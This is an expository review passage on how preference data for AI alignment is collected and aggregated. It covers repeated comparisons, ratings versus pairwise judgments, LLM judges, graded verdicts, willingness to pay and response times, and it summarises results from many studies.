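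A good average can also hide poor results for one group. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) examines whether a method can achieve Nash learning's guarantee for many overlapping groups of users at once.

### Asking the same person again

The limits above apply when each person makes one comparison. If each person answered the same question many times, a developer could estimate each person's utility gap and average the results. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) works out how many repetitions this takes when people follow the Bradley-Terry formula with a known β.

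The obvious method, averaging maximum-likelihood estimates of each person's gap that are kept within the possible range, works poorly. If someone's true gap is already the largest possible, errors can only make the estimate too small, and adding more people does not cancel a bias they share. If the difference between two models' average utilities is halved, this method needs about four times as many repetitions per person to tell them apart.

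Better methods need only a fixed number of extra repetitions each time the difference halves, and Aiyer and Shao prove that no method can improve on this in general. One of these methods builds on an unbiased way to measure a gap. A person answers the same question repeatedly until their answer changes. If they first chose A three times in a row, this adds 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 to the count in A's favor, and an opening run of B's adds to B's count in the same way. Over many trials, the average net count in A's favor equals the person's gap between A and B in Bradley-Terry units. For someone who chooses A with probability 0.73, that average is about 1.

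If each person answers only once, every count is either 1 or −1, and the average is the margin of the vote. That margin is the first part of the measurement, and repeated comparisons supply the rest. To keep the number of questions low, Aiyer and Shao's method stops at a random point and gives extra weight to the later answers it collects. In simulations, it used an average of between 1 and 2.24 comparisons per person and task.

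This is encouraging, but the theory treats β as fixed, and more consistent people need more repetitions. Very large gaps, like the low-income students' gap of 10, would take too many judgments to measure. The theory also assumes that each answer is independent of the last, although people may remember what they said. Platforms also rarely collect repeated judgments. Aiyer and Shao point out that Chatbot Arena's January 2024 data had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, fewer than three per user, and these were not repeated votes on the same pair.

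When each record contains two judgments by the same person, Shirali and colleagues can estimate how much utility gaps vary between people and partly correct DPO for the disagreement. In their simulation with three groups, ordinary DPO favored a compromise, while the corrected version favored the responses with the highest average utility.

If every group judges every pair, average utility can be recovered exactly from the cases where all groups agree. Suppose five groups of equal size each send one representative. Four lose 1 unit of utility from the aid information, and the fifth gains 10. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the odds that all five choose the information rather than all five rejecting it are exp(10 − 4), or about 403 to 1. The exponent is the sum of the five utility gaps, which is five times the average gap of 1.2.

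The drawback is that all five would agree in only about one of every 190 panels. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three groups, any DPO-like method guaranteed to find the best model must discard every pair on which the groups disagree. When they trained language models on artificial preferences about length, this approach raised agreement with average utility from 89.6% to 93.9% for reward models and from 67.4% to 71.7% for DPO. But they resampled the simulated annotators for each pair until all of them agreed, which would be expensive with real people. They suggest that training a separate reward model for each group and averaging the scores may be more practical.

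### What ratings would have to measure

Ratings seem to be a much simpler solution. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that fitting a model to people's utilities by least squares recovers the average utility of each response, even when hidden context affects the judgments. If students could report their utilities of −1 and 10 directly, averaging one report from each student would give the correct value of 1.2.

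Real scales don't allow such reports. Suppose high-income students rate the aid information 3 and the alternative 4, and low-income students rate them 5 and 1. Both responses then average 3.4. The scale allows a difference of at most four steps, so a tenfold difference in stakes appears as a fourfold one. The ratings still do better than the vote, which the aid information lost by 80 to 20, but they no longer show that it is the better response.

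The result also depends on annotators using the rating scale in the same way. If everyone rates both responses, an annotator's leniency cancels out because it raises both ratings equally, but differences in how widely annotators spread their ratings don't cancel. For example, if high-income students rated the aid information 2 instead of 3 for the same small inconvenience, the aid information would lose by 0.8 points.

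People must also report truthfully. High-income students could rate the aid information 1 and the alternative 5 to get their way, and the aid information would lose by 2.4 points. Comparisons can be manipulated too. In the earlier example, where B had the highest Borda score, the 60% who prefer A could falsely claim to prefer C to B, which would lower B's score from 0.7 to 0.4 and let A win with 0.6. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) cites a proposed training method that makes such lies nearly useless by taking a median of separately fitted models. Annotators with no stake in the result have little reason to lie, but users who want a product to change might have one.

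Even if people rated honestly on a perfect scale, we still wouldn't know whether one person's 10 is worth ten times another person's 1. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) defends adding utilities with economist John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem. The theorem applies when individuals and society both choose rationally between gambles, society treats everyone symmetrically, and society is indifferent between two options whenever every individual is. Society must then rank outcomes by the sum of individual utilities.

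Harsanyi's theorem supports adding people's utilities but does not provide a common unit for them. A person's choices between gambles fix their utilities only up to a zero point and a unit, so doubling all of one person's utilities would describe the same choices but double that person's influence on the sum. *The Sign Estimator* also acknowledges that its utilities concern definite outcomes, not the gambles the theorem is about.

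Fan, Kwon and Zhu (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Ranking with Heterogeneous Preferences*, estimate separate Bradley-Terry scores for each user. Adding a constant to all of one user's scores doesn't change the predicted comparisons, so they set each user's average score to zero. This choice doesn't affect which response has the highest average score across users, because shifting one user's scores changes every response's average equally. It would matter to a developer who wanted to help the worst-off user, since that requires comparing users' absolute levels.

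The ranking depends on the unit of utility, and Bradley-Terry scores measure each person's utility in units of that person's own noise. If high-income students judged ten times as consistently as low-income students, their loss of 1 would appear as a loss of 10, and the estimated average would be −6 instead of 1.2. Averaging such scores gives more influence to people who answer more consistently, whether or not they have more at stake.

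One alternative is to rescale everyone's utilities so that their best response is worth 1 and their worst is worth 0. With only two responses, everyone then has a gap of 1, and the average reproduces the 80-to-20 vote. The claim that students are better off with the aid information therefore depends on judging that paying for college matters more than skipping an irrelevant paragraph. Most people would accept that judgment, but it does not come from the students' comparisons, and their ratings support it only if a point on the scale means the same to each of them. Shirali and colleagues treat how to weigh people as a social and policy question, and note that a policymaker might choose to give more weight to disadvantaged groups.

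## Experiments that collect both ratings and comparisons

Averaging people's ratings can correct a misleading vote only if the ratings and the votes reflect the same judgments. Researchers have tested whether they do by having people, and later language models, both rate and compare the same items.

### Turning ratings into comparisons

Researchers can turn ratings into comparisons by checking which item got the higher number, but they can't recover the ratings from the comparisons. Ratings therefore seem to contain at least as much information as comparisons.

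Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) showed in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* that this reasoning fails for human judges. They ran seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and randomly assigned the 100 people in each task to give numbers or make comparisons. In one task, people either estimated the distances between pairs of cities or said which of two distances was longer. The researchers then converted the numbers into comparisons, counting each tie as half an error.

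| Task | Errors in direct comparisons | Errors in converted numbers | Median time, comparisons | Median time, numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |
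| Advertising taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Counting spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |

The search results and taglines had no right answers, so their rows show how often participants disagreed with each other. Direct comparisons did better in every task. The smallest differences could be due to chance, but the difference is very large for city distances, which people's estimates ordered little better than random guessing would have.

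Converting ratings into comparisons adds error because it combines the mistakes in two judgments. Suppose two items differ in quality by 1 unit and each rating has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. The error in the difference between the ratings has a standard deviation of 1.41, so the better item gets the higher rating 76% of the time. Someone who compares the items directly, with a single error of standard deviation 1, picks the better one 84% of the time. Direct comparison can also avoid some errors, since a person may have no idea how many miles separate two cities and still know which of two pairs of cities is farther apart. Shah and colleagues conclude that people do not compare items by scoring each one and checking which score is higher.

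A single rating can carry more information than a single comparison, so lower noise alone does not settle which format to use. For the same number of judgments, estimates of quality provably improve at the same rate in both formats as data accumulates, and which format is more accurate depends on how noisy each one is. The proven bounds guarantee that comparisons are more accurate only when the noise in a comparison is less than about a ninth of the noise in a rating. For a wide range of noise levels, the bounds do not determine which format is better. The practical advice is to try both formats on a few items with known answers, which is difficult when the items are poems or advice.

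### Disagreement between ratings and choices

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, ran a similar experiment with chatbot responses from Alpaca-7B, a small early model. One group of 13 annotators rated single responses from 1 to 7. A separate group of 13 saw the same responses in 500 pairs and, for each pair, either chose the better response or called them equal. The researchers combined three annotators' judgments in each format, converted the ratings into comparisons, and checked whether these matched the direct comparisons. They did the same with 42,000 pairs judged by the language model GPT-3.5-Turbo.

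| Verdicts from the two formats | Humans | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| "Equal" in one format only | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| Opposite responses preferred | 14.2% | 8.9% |

Ratings and comparisons therefore gave different results on 59.4% of pairs for humans and 58% for the model. (The paper's introduction swaps these figures.) Only about a quarter of the differences for humans were true reversals, where the two formats led to opposite preferences. When both formats showed a preference, it was for the same response 66% of the time.

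Most of the disagreements are about whether to call a tie, and this is also true when everyone uses the same format. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five people compared the same 120 pairs of answers. In 63% of their disagreements, one person called a tie and the other picked a side. When both people picked a side, they usually agreed.

Much of the 59.4% may thus be ordinary disagreement between annotators. Bansal and colleagues also checked how well one annotator's comparisons matched the majority of three others and found 62.7% agreement, giving half credit when only one side said "equal". Agreement between ratings and comparisons, scored the same way, is 63.1%, so people who used different formats agreed about as well as people who used the same one. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because the match between formats combines three annotators on each side.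 This should reduce noise and raise agreement, so the format may still have had some effect.

In a further test, annotators rated both responses in a pair side by side. Those ratings disagreed with the ratings of single responses on 58% of pairs. Seeing the other response may change how people rate, but confirming this would require knowing how often two sets of single-response ratings disagree.

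Bansal and colleagues suggest that annotators attend to different qualities when rating responses than when comparing them. In one example, annotators who compared two responses chose the denser one and found the other dull, while those who rated them marked the denser one down for not following the instructions. The paper's abstract describes the opposite tendency, with raters favoring density and annotators who make comparisons favoring accuracy. The examples show that people can apply different standards in the two formats, but not that the standards differ in a consistent direction.

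### Ratings and choices from the same annotators

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, found much closer agreement. Their annotators saw a prompt with two responses and rated each response on five-point scales for helpfulness and four other qualities. They then marked one response as slightly better, better or much better. They could not call a tie, but they could report that neither response was valid. Most pairs had three to five annotators.

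The difference between the two helpfulness ratings correlated at 0.90 with the preference, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. Yet annotators showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness ratings. Wang and colleagues take this as support for their view that comparisons capture differences too fine for a five-point scale.

That is plausible, but their way of combining votes could also produce such preferences when annotators had none. For each pair they kept the three most similar votes, averaged them on a scale from −3 to 3, and rounded the result. Suppose annotators saw no difference and marked a random response as slightly better. Three annotators would all pick the same response 25% of the time, and any other split would round to zero. With four annotators, at least three would agree 62.5% of the time, and with five they always would. If enough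 pairs had four or five annotators, random choices could explain all of the 45.5%.

The same selection affects the agreement figures, which are weighted kappas. A weighted kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and it penalizes large disagreements more than small ones.

| Votes included | Kappa |
|---|---|
| All votes | 0.489 |
| Three most similar votes, without the 10% of pairs where these spread over more than two points | 0.843 |
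| Also without pairs whose average rounded to zero | 0.878 |

Filters like these raise kappa even when annotators vote at random. If three annotators chose randomly among the six options, dropping pairs with widely spread votes would give a kappa of 0.83, and also dropping pairs with near-zero averages would raise it to 0.86, although far fewer pairs would remain. The raw kappa of 0.489, which Wang and colleagues call moderate, better reflects how well the annotators agreed about the direction and strength of preferences.

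They excluded the near-zero averages, 22% of the sample, because such pairs might add noise to training. This is reasonable when training requires a winner for every pair, but it discards the best evidence of which responses were about equally good. Keeping only the three most similar votes also discards strong minority preferences, such as one vote that B is much better against four that A is slightly better.

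### Why the two studies seem to conflict

A match on 40.6% of pairs and a correlation of 0.90 look incompatible, but the studies measured different things in different ways:

| | Bansal and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who judged | Separate groups for ratings and comparisons | The same people for both |
| Order | Raters saw one response at a time | Annotators saw both responses, rated them, then chose |
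| Ties | Allowed, and a mismatch if only one format had one | Not allowed, but averages could round to zero |
| Measure of agreement | Share of pairs with the same verdict | Correlation with the size of the rating difference |

Someone who has just rated two responses 4 and 2 will rarely prefer the one rated 2, so the correlation partly measures whether people stay consistent with the ratings they just gave. It also gives most weight to large differences. A slight preference between two responses with equal ratings barely lowers a correlation, but Bansal and colleagues count it as a full disagreement.

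Neither design isolates the effect of the format. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) came closer by having the same experts judge the same items both ways. Fifteen experts, five for each of three categories, judged 150 Chinese paintings on five aspects, such as composition. They rated each painting from 1 to 5 and compared half of all possible pairs in each category, with ties allowed. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement between the experts' rankings was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. Agreement was higher for comparisons in 14 of the 15 combinations of category and aspect.

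Each expert made 612 comparisons for every 50 ratings, which alone would make the rankings from comparisons more stable. The researchers report that comparisons kept this advantage when they equalized the number of judgments. Rating fifty paintings on a five-point scale must also produce many ties, so part of the advantage may come from the coarse scale.

*Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025) compared annotators who saw two translations side by side with annotators who saw one at a time. When the translations came from the two best systems, the side-by-side annotators agreed with each other more. For other pairs of systems, whether they agreed more depended on the languages.

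### Reward models trained on each format

Bansal and colleagues also tested whether the format matters for training. They trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its comparisons, without the ties. Each reward model picked the best of 64 Alpaca-7B answers to each of 553 new instructions. Human annotators then judged the chosen answers against those of an OpenAI model, DaVinci-003, and the researchers counted ties as half a win. The table shows how many percentage points each reward model added to Alpaca's win rate:

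| How people judged the answers | Reward model trained on ratings | Reward model trained on comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| By comparisons | 5.3 | 11.2 |
| By ratings | 5.0 | 4.3 |

Each evaluation method favored the model trained on the same kind of feedback, whether the judges were people or GPT-3.5-Turbo. The comparison-trained model led by 5.9 points when people compared answers, but the rating-trained model led by only 0.7 points when people rated them, which is well within chance for 553 instructions. Ratings may have distinguished the two models less well because frequent ties pull win rates toward one half.

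Wang and colleagues trained reward models on ratings and comparisons of the same responses, starting from the same 70-billion-parameter language model. The first model learned to predict helpfulness ratings by least squares, a method called regression. It scored 93.0 on RewardBench. The others learned from the preferences through three versions of the Bradley-Terry loss. If the chosen response leads by a gap g, and m is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better", the losses are

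ordinary: −log σ(g)

margin: −log σ(g − m)

scaled: −m log σ(g),

where σ is the Bradley-Terry curve. For a gap of 1 and a response marked "much better", the ordinary loss is 0.31, the margin loss 2.13 and the scaled loss 0.94. The margin loss asks for a larger lead when the preference is stronger, which treats one step on the annotators' scale as one unit of quality. The scaled loss has the same effect as including the pair three times.

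| Loss | Trained from scratch | Started from the regression model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Scaled | 92.7 | 93.7 |

The best model trained only on comparisons scored 92.7 on RewardBench, close to the 93.0 from ratings alone. RewardBench has 2,985 test items, so a difference that small could easily be chance. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format matters little as long as the training uses all the information in the annotations. The best result, 93.7, came from training on ratings first and then on comparisons with the scaled loss. When the second stage instead used the ordinary loss, which ignores the strengths of the preferences, the model scored slightly below ratings alone. A further adjustment raised the best model to 94.1, the top score on RewardBench as of October 1, 2024.

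Weighting votes by strength brings the result closer to average utility, but a scale with three steps can only help so much. In the college example, suppose 80% of students found the response without aid information slightly better (a weight of 1) and 20% found the response with it much better (a weight of 3). The weighted votes would be 0.8 against 0.6, so the response with aid information would still lose.

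RewardBench only tests whether a model prefers the right response, so it doesn't measure the main advantage of training on ratings, which is that the scores have a fixed meaning. The regression model's scores usually stayed between 0 and 4, where 0 meant unhelpful and 4 perfectly helpful. The best Bradley-Terry model's scores on the benchmark ranged from −33.5 to 2.7 and had meaning only relative to other responses to the same prompt. A developer who wants to discard every response below a fixed standard can use the regression scores but not the Bradley-Terry ones.

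Developers who have only ratings sometimes convert them into comparisons. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) turned scientists' ratings of AI-generated hypotheses into pairs and trained Bradley-Terry models on them, dropping ties because this raised accuracy. The best model correctly predicted about 61% of held-out preferences. In early experiments, Wang and colleagues had found that converted ratings worked comparatively poorly for this kind of training.

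### Language models that score and compare

Much of this work now uses language models as annotators, and they have the same difficulty with ratings as people do. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found that some models used as judges gave even rejected responses an average of 7 to 8 out of 10. One 70-billion-parameter judge scored the preferred response strictly higher in only 50.1% of pairs. Judges' ratings can also conflict with their comparisons. *TrustJudge* (2025) describes cases in which the response with the lower score wins the direct comparison.

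Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 judge 7,000 pairs of answers both ways, using reference scores supplied with the data as the standard. "Recovery" in the table is the share of the possible improvement over random choice that the judge achieved by picking the answer it preferred:

| GPT-5's method | Ties | Correct when it chose | Recovery |
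|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring each answer from 0 to 100 | 59.8% | 75.2% | 21.1% |
| Comparing the two answers | 3.9% | 81.1% | 61.2% |

GPT-5 used only about 20 of the scale's 101 values. On pairs where its scores tied but the reference scores differed, it almost always chose an answer when asked to compare, and it was right 78.5% of the time. It could therefore detect many differences that its scores did not show. The recovery figures include 500 very easy pairs. The gains were also less consistent when the judge had to pick the best of four answers.

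GPT-5's scores were better for judging which prompts received good answers than for choosing between answers to the same prompt. Comparisons within a prompt can only do the second. The scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores across all prompts and answers, but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Landesberg treats the 0.47 figure as misleading, which it is for choosing between answers, but it is the relevant evidence for judging which prompts received good answers at all. Together with Landesberg's breakdown of the variance, it implies a correlation of about 0.53 between GPT-5's average score for a prompt and the reference average.

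Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, reached the opposite conclusion about which format to trust. They wrote responses that followed a set of formatting instructions equally well, then made some of them more assertive, wordier or more flattering. They asked four language models to judge only whether the responses followed the instructions. The models correctly gave tied scores in 85% to 93% of cases, but declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of comparisons, although that was an option.

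In a second test, the researchers rewrote the response that a judge had liked less, adding one of these features. This reversed the judge's preference in about 35% of comparisons but only 9% of scores. The quality of these responses had not been verified, so some rewrites may have been real improvements.

The two results are consistent if comparing responses makes a judge more sensitive to every difference, relevant or not. In Landesberg's data, most pairs differed in reference quality, so a judge that noticed more differences was usually right. Tripathi and colleagues removed the relevant differences from their first test and left only differences in style. A judge that rarely calls ties will then confidently pick a winner even though neither response is better. The safer format depends on whether the responses are likely to differ more in substance or in style. As models improve and their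 answers become equally correct, style may account for more of the difference.

Judges can also be indecisive when they compare. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) asked four language models which of two passages better answered a search query. Between 24% and 45% of comparisons ended in ties because the model changed its choice when the passages swapped places. In nearly a third of cases, the models treated an unacceptable passage as equal to the best one. But *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that the comparisons responsible for most of the inconsistency often matter least for recovering the ranking, since they involve items of similar quality.

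### Raters with unknown standards

Judges can agree on a ranking but give different absolute scores. In *Autoregressive Mosaics* (2026), two models judged the output of eight language models. One judge's average score was 0.7 to 1.1 points higher for every model, but both judges ranked the eight in the same order. Such an offset doesn't affect the ranking if each judge scores everything on a fine scale, but on a coarse scale it can greatly increase the amount of data needed to rank the models.

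Villemaud, Sankagiri and Grossglauser (2025), in *Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings*, study the extreme case of a scale with two values, like a thumbs-up. Each user approves every item whose quality exceeds a personal threshold. Users make no errors and agree on the order of the items, but nobody knows their thresholds in advance. One user can divide the items into only two groups, so to separate two neighboring items, the platform must find a user whose threshold falls between them. Such users are rarer when the items are closer in quality.

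Ranking n items almost perfectly from ratings provably takes a number of users proportional to n². If thresholds and qualities have the same distribution, the items' positions after m users are still wrong by a total of about 2n²/m places in the worst case. For 100 items, that is about 20 places after 1,000 users and 2 after 10,000. Sorting the same items by comparisons takes a number of judgments proportional to n log n, or roughly 700 for 100 items, and any one user could make all of them.

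Differences in raters' leniency, usually treated as a nuisance, are useful here because if everyone had the same threshold, no number of users could divide the items into more than two groups. Real ratings are noisier but have more levels, and real comparisons contain mistakes, so the figures illustrate the disadvantage of a coarse scale but do not predict its size.

### Combining the two formats

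Pearce and Erosheva's joint model, described at the start, uses both ratings and comparisons. *The Benefits of Diversity* (Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues, 2026) treats a rating as a comparison with a fictitious item whose quality the model learns. A positive rating counts as a win over that item and a negative rating as a loss. Frick and colleagues used a similar method to learn from both-bad votes.

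In simulations with 100 items and a fixed budget, ratings alone, comparisons alone and an even split initially recovered the true qualities about equally well, with comparisons alone slightly ahead. Mixing the formats did better once comparisons used more of the budget than ratings, a few items were far better than the rest, errors about the best items counted most, and the program used the ratings to choose which items to compare. In the most favorable case, the correlation with the true qualities rose from about 0.6 for either format alone to over 0.9. Any split that gave each format at least a tenth of the budget did about equally well.

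It makes sense to use ratings first because they take less effort than comparisons and can quickly rule out weak items, leaving the comparisons for the strongest. But the test gave the mixture an unfair advantage. The program that used only comparisons had no ratings to guide it and chose its pairs at random, although it could have used early comparisons to decide which items deserved more attention. Part of the mixture's gain therefore comes from choosing pairs well rather than from having two kinds of data.

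Zhao, Lin and colleagues combined the formats to give their paintings scores with an absolute meaning. They first estimated quality from the comparisons. Then they used paintings whose ratings the experts agreed on as anchors, and converted each quality q into a score from 1 to 5:

score = 1 + 4 / (1 + exp(−(aq + b))).

The anchors determine the constants a and b, which set the unit and level that comparisons leave open. To check the result, the researchers estimated quality with both Davidson's model of ties and Elo, a chess system that adjusts scores after each contest. The final scores from the two methods differed by an average of 0.16 points. The difference grew to 0.28 when the researchers estimated quality without the anchors.

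This shows that the scores depend little on the estimation method, but their overall level could still be wrong because both methods used the same anchors. If the five experts for a category were all too generous, both sets of scores would be too high. The researchers therefore describe the scale as one the experts agreed on, not a universal one. The scale also holds only while standards stay the same, and the standards of Chatbot Arena's voters seem to have risen.

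*PaTaRM* (2025) uses comparisons alone to train a reward model that scores one response at a time. This avoids the cost of collecting ratings, but the scores aren't tied to an absolute scale of quality.

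## Experiments that ask how much better a response is

Researchers can measure how much better one response is than another without asking for ratings. They have collected graded judgments such as "slightly better", asked annotators how much they would pay for the better response, and timed their choices. All three methods measure the gap between two responses, so none measures how good either response is on its own. For example, someone might pay the same $5 to replace a dangerous answer with a useless one as to replace a good answer with an excellent one.

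### Graded verdicts

Statisticians often model graded verdicts the way they model ratings, except that the thresholds divide the perceived gap between two responses. With three verdicts and logistic noise this is the Rao-Kupper model of ties, as *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012), a review, points out. With five verdicts and thresholds at −2, −0.5, 0.5 and 2, the model predicts:

| Quality gap | A much better | A slightly better | About the same | B slightly better | B much better | A chosen in a forced choice |
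|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 35% | 20% | 13% | 5% | 73% |
| 3 | 73% | 19% | 5% | 2% | 1% | 95% |
| 5 | 95% | 4% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 99% |

Grades help most when one response nearly always wins. As the gap grows from 3 to 5, A's share of forced choices rises by 4 percentage points, but its share of "much better" verdicts rises by 22.

Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, trained reward models with this formula on human verdicts with seven grades. They object that the fixed margins and weights in the losses used with HelpSteer2 don't come from any model of how people assign grades. Their method instead learns the thresholds from the data. It needs a penalty on large thresholds because, once a model fits every training verdict, scaling up all scores and thresholds together keeps lowering the loss.

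Their best version predicted the exact grade for 29.7% of 448 held-out pairs and came within one grade for 72.5%. A model trained with fixed margins reached 16.1% and 48.7%, even after the researchers fitted thresholds to its scores. The benefit for predicting which response is better was less clear. The best version had the highest average in seven of twelve combinations of benchmark, dataset and base model. Shifting the training labels by one grade barely changed its RewardBench score, so that benchmark is a poor test of whether a model has learned preference strength.

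The formula also assumes equal noise for every pair. With the thresholds above, "A slightly better" can never make up more than 36% of the verdicts, so the model cannot represent near-unanimous agreement that a difference is small. Nearly every annotator might agree, for example, that removing an obvious typo makes a response slightly better.

In *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) interpret grades as estimates of how many people prefer A. They suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of the population would prefer A. Their theory requires the average label to equal the true share, whatever the scale. If 80% of people prefer A, labeling A "better" (worth 1) 60% of the time and "same" (0.5) 40% of the time satisfies this condition, since 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8.

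Under this condition, plain choices and finer labels lead to the same reward model given unlimited data. With limited data, a finer scale provably gives a model the same or less opportunity to fit noise. Liu, Pan and colleagues defend the condition by citing Francis Galton's report that 787 guesses of an ox's weight averaged 1,197 pounds, one pound below the truth. But averaging removes only errors that cancel. If 95% of people prefer A and every annotator calls it "slightly better", the average label is 0.75, and adding annotators won't bring it closer to 0.95.

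Their experiments used labels generated from a strong reward model, which satisfied the condition by design. The table shows the accuracy on RewardBench of two small models trained on these labels:

| Labels | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Two levels | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact probabilities | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Most of the gain came from adding a middle option. On held-out pairs from the training collection, accuracy differed by less than one point between label types.

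These grades measure the comparison probability more precisely, but they don't measure preference strength. An annotator following the suggested instructions should give the typo pair the highest grade, because almost everyone would prefer the corrected response. Real grades can also be unstable. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* found "slightly better" verdicts so inconsistent after three days that it built its reward model from only the 291 "much better" pairs.

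### Willingness to pay

Dollars are a clearer unit than grades, because $5 is five times $1. Whitfill and Slocum, who proved that win records cannot determine every trade-off between prompts, used dollar amounts to build a dataset called CardinalPrefs. Five annotators, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers, compared pairs of responses and stated the most they would pay to get the better one instead of the worse. They made over 25,000 judgments and reported that each one took about 6% to 10% longer than a plain comparison.

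The amounts often look sensible. In one example, an annotator put a value of 6.34 on replacing a spreadsheet error message with a real answer about data structures. In another, a more formal and informative explanation of "nuclear family" was worth only 0.13 more than an accurate alternative.

To make the annotators comparable, Whitfill and Slocum divided each person's values by their standard deviation. They then trained the model to match the payments, using the loss

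(score of A − score of B − payment for A over B)².

If the payment is 3, score gaps of 1 and 5 both give a loss of 4, and a gap of 3 gives a loss of zero. One judgment therefore sets a finite target, unlike with the Bradley-Terry loss. If data is unlimited and the payments reflect the developer's true values, this approach provably finds the best available model. In the experiments, Whitfill and Slocum applied the loss to DPO.

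### Training on payments

The first experiment compared pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, few enough for annotators to say which model they preferred overall. Payment-based training and DPO each used the judgments on individual prompts to choose between the two models:

| Cases | Payment-based training chose the preferred model | DPO chose the preferred model |
|---|---|---|
| All 401 | 90.3% | 83.3% |
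| The 48 where the methods disagreed | 91.7% | 33.3% |

The percentages in the second row add up to more than 100 because either choice counted as correct when the annotator liked both models equally. They imply 12 such ties, 32 cases in which only payment-based training was right, and 4 in which only DPO was.

The two methods agreed in 88% of cases, so knowing preference strength usually didn't change the choice, but it helped a great deal when it did. The effect may be somewhat exaggerated, because Whitfill and Slocum piloted several ways of assigning the judgments to annotators and expanded the one that looked promising. Annotators who had just priced three improvements may also have added up the prices when choosing a model.

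The second experiment used preferences simulated by a reward model. Payment-based training used the exact difference in score between two responses, while DPO used only which response scored higher. Payment-based training produced a language model with a 50% higher average reward, and did better after 2,000 training steps than DPO did after 14,000. Its advantage was largest on pairs with large differences. The labels contained no errors, and the same reward model evaluated the results, so the experiment shows how much perfect information about preference strength helps, not how much human payments would.

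The third experiment trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on the human data. In the table, "agreement" is how often the trained model favored the response that the annotator preferred:

| Measure | DPO | Payment-based training |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Agreement, weighted by payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Agreement, weighted by importance as judged by an AI model | 46.0% | 49.0% |
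| Agreement on differences of substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Agreement on differences of style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

These results fit the idea that payment-based training concentrates on important differences at the expense of style, but they are weak. Both methods' overall agreement was close to chance. The style figures match 6 and 5 correct answers out of 9, so they may come from very few pairs. Arena-Hard has 500 prompts, so the difference in wins is about ten prompts, and both models lost to GPT-4 more than 94% of the time.

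The results also depended heavily on how strongly training kept the model near its starting point. With a weaker constraint, payment-based training reached 65.0% agreement and DPO reached 50.0%. With a stronger one, both fell to 34.0%, well below chance. When agreement was weighted by payment, payment-based training did better than DPO in both settings, which is some support for the method.

### What the payments measure

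The payments were hypothetical, though Whitfill and Slocum cite a review of earlier experiments as evidence that hypothetical and real payments are not very different. If annotators inflate every payment by the same factor, dividing by the standard deviation removes the error, but it does not help if they inflate payments only for topics that sound important, such as medicine. The prompts also came from existing datasets, so annotators were pricing answers to other people's questions.

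Wealth is another complication, since $5 matters less to a rich annotator than to a poor one. Dividing by the standard deviation removes this difference, but it also removes real differences in how much people care, as rescaling everyone's utilities did in the college example.

Dividing each annotator's payments by their standard deviation doesn't change which model comes out ahead when there is a single annotator, but with several it can distort the trade-offs between prompts that the payments are supposed to measure. Only one annotator priced each training pair. Suppose one annotator priced responses to medical questions, with a standard deviation of $5, and another priced poems, with a standard deviation of $0.50. After the division, a $5 medical improvement would count the same as a $0.50 improvement to a poem. Assigning pairs to annotators at random would largely prevent this.

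Five annotators are also too few to represent a chatbot's users. They agreed about 67% of the time on a small set of pairs that several of them judged. The dataset mixes judgments in dollars with judgments in multiples of a reference improvement, which may not be equivalent.

### Response time

How long people take to choose may reveal the strength of a preference without any extra questions. Psychologists often explain the connection with a drift-diffusion model. Evidence builds up in favor of the better option at an average speed equal to the quality gap, with random fluctuations, until it reaches a barrier at a or −a and the person chooses. This gives

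P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2a × gap))

average decision time = a × tanh(a × gap) / gap,

where tanh is a curve that rises from 0 toward 1 as its input grows from zero. The first formula is the Bradley-Terry model with a different unit of quality. With a set to 1, the predictions are:

| Quality gap | Chance of choosing A | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
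| 2 | 0.98 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 0.9997 | 0.25 |

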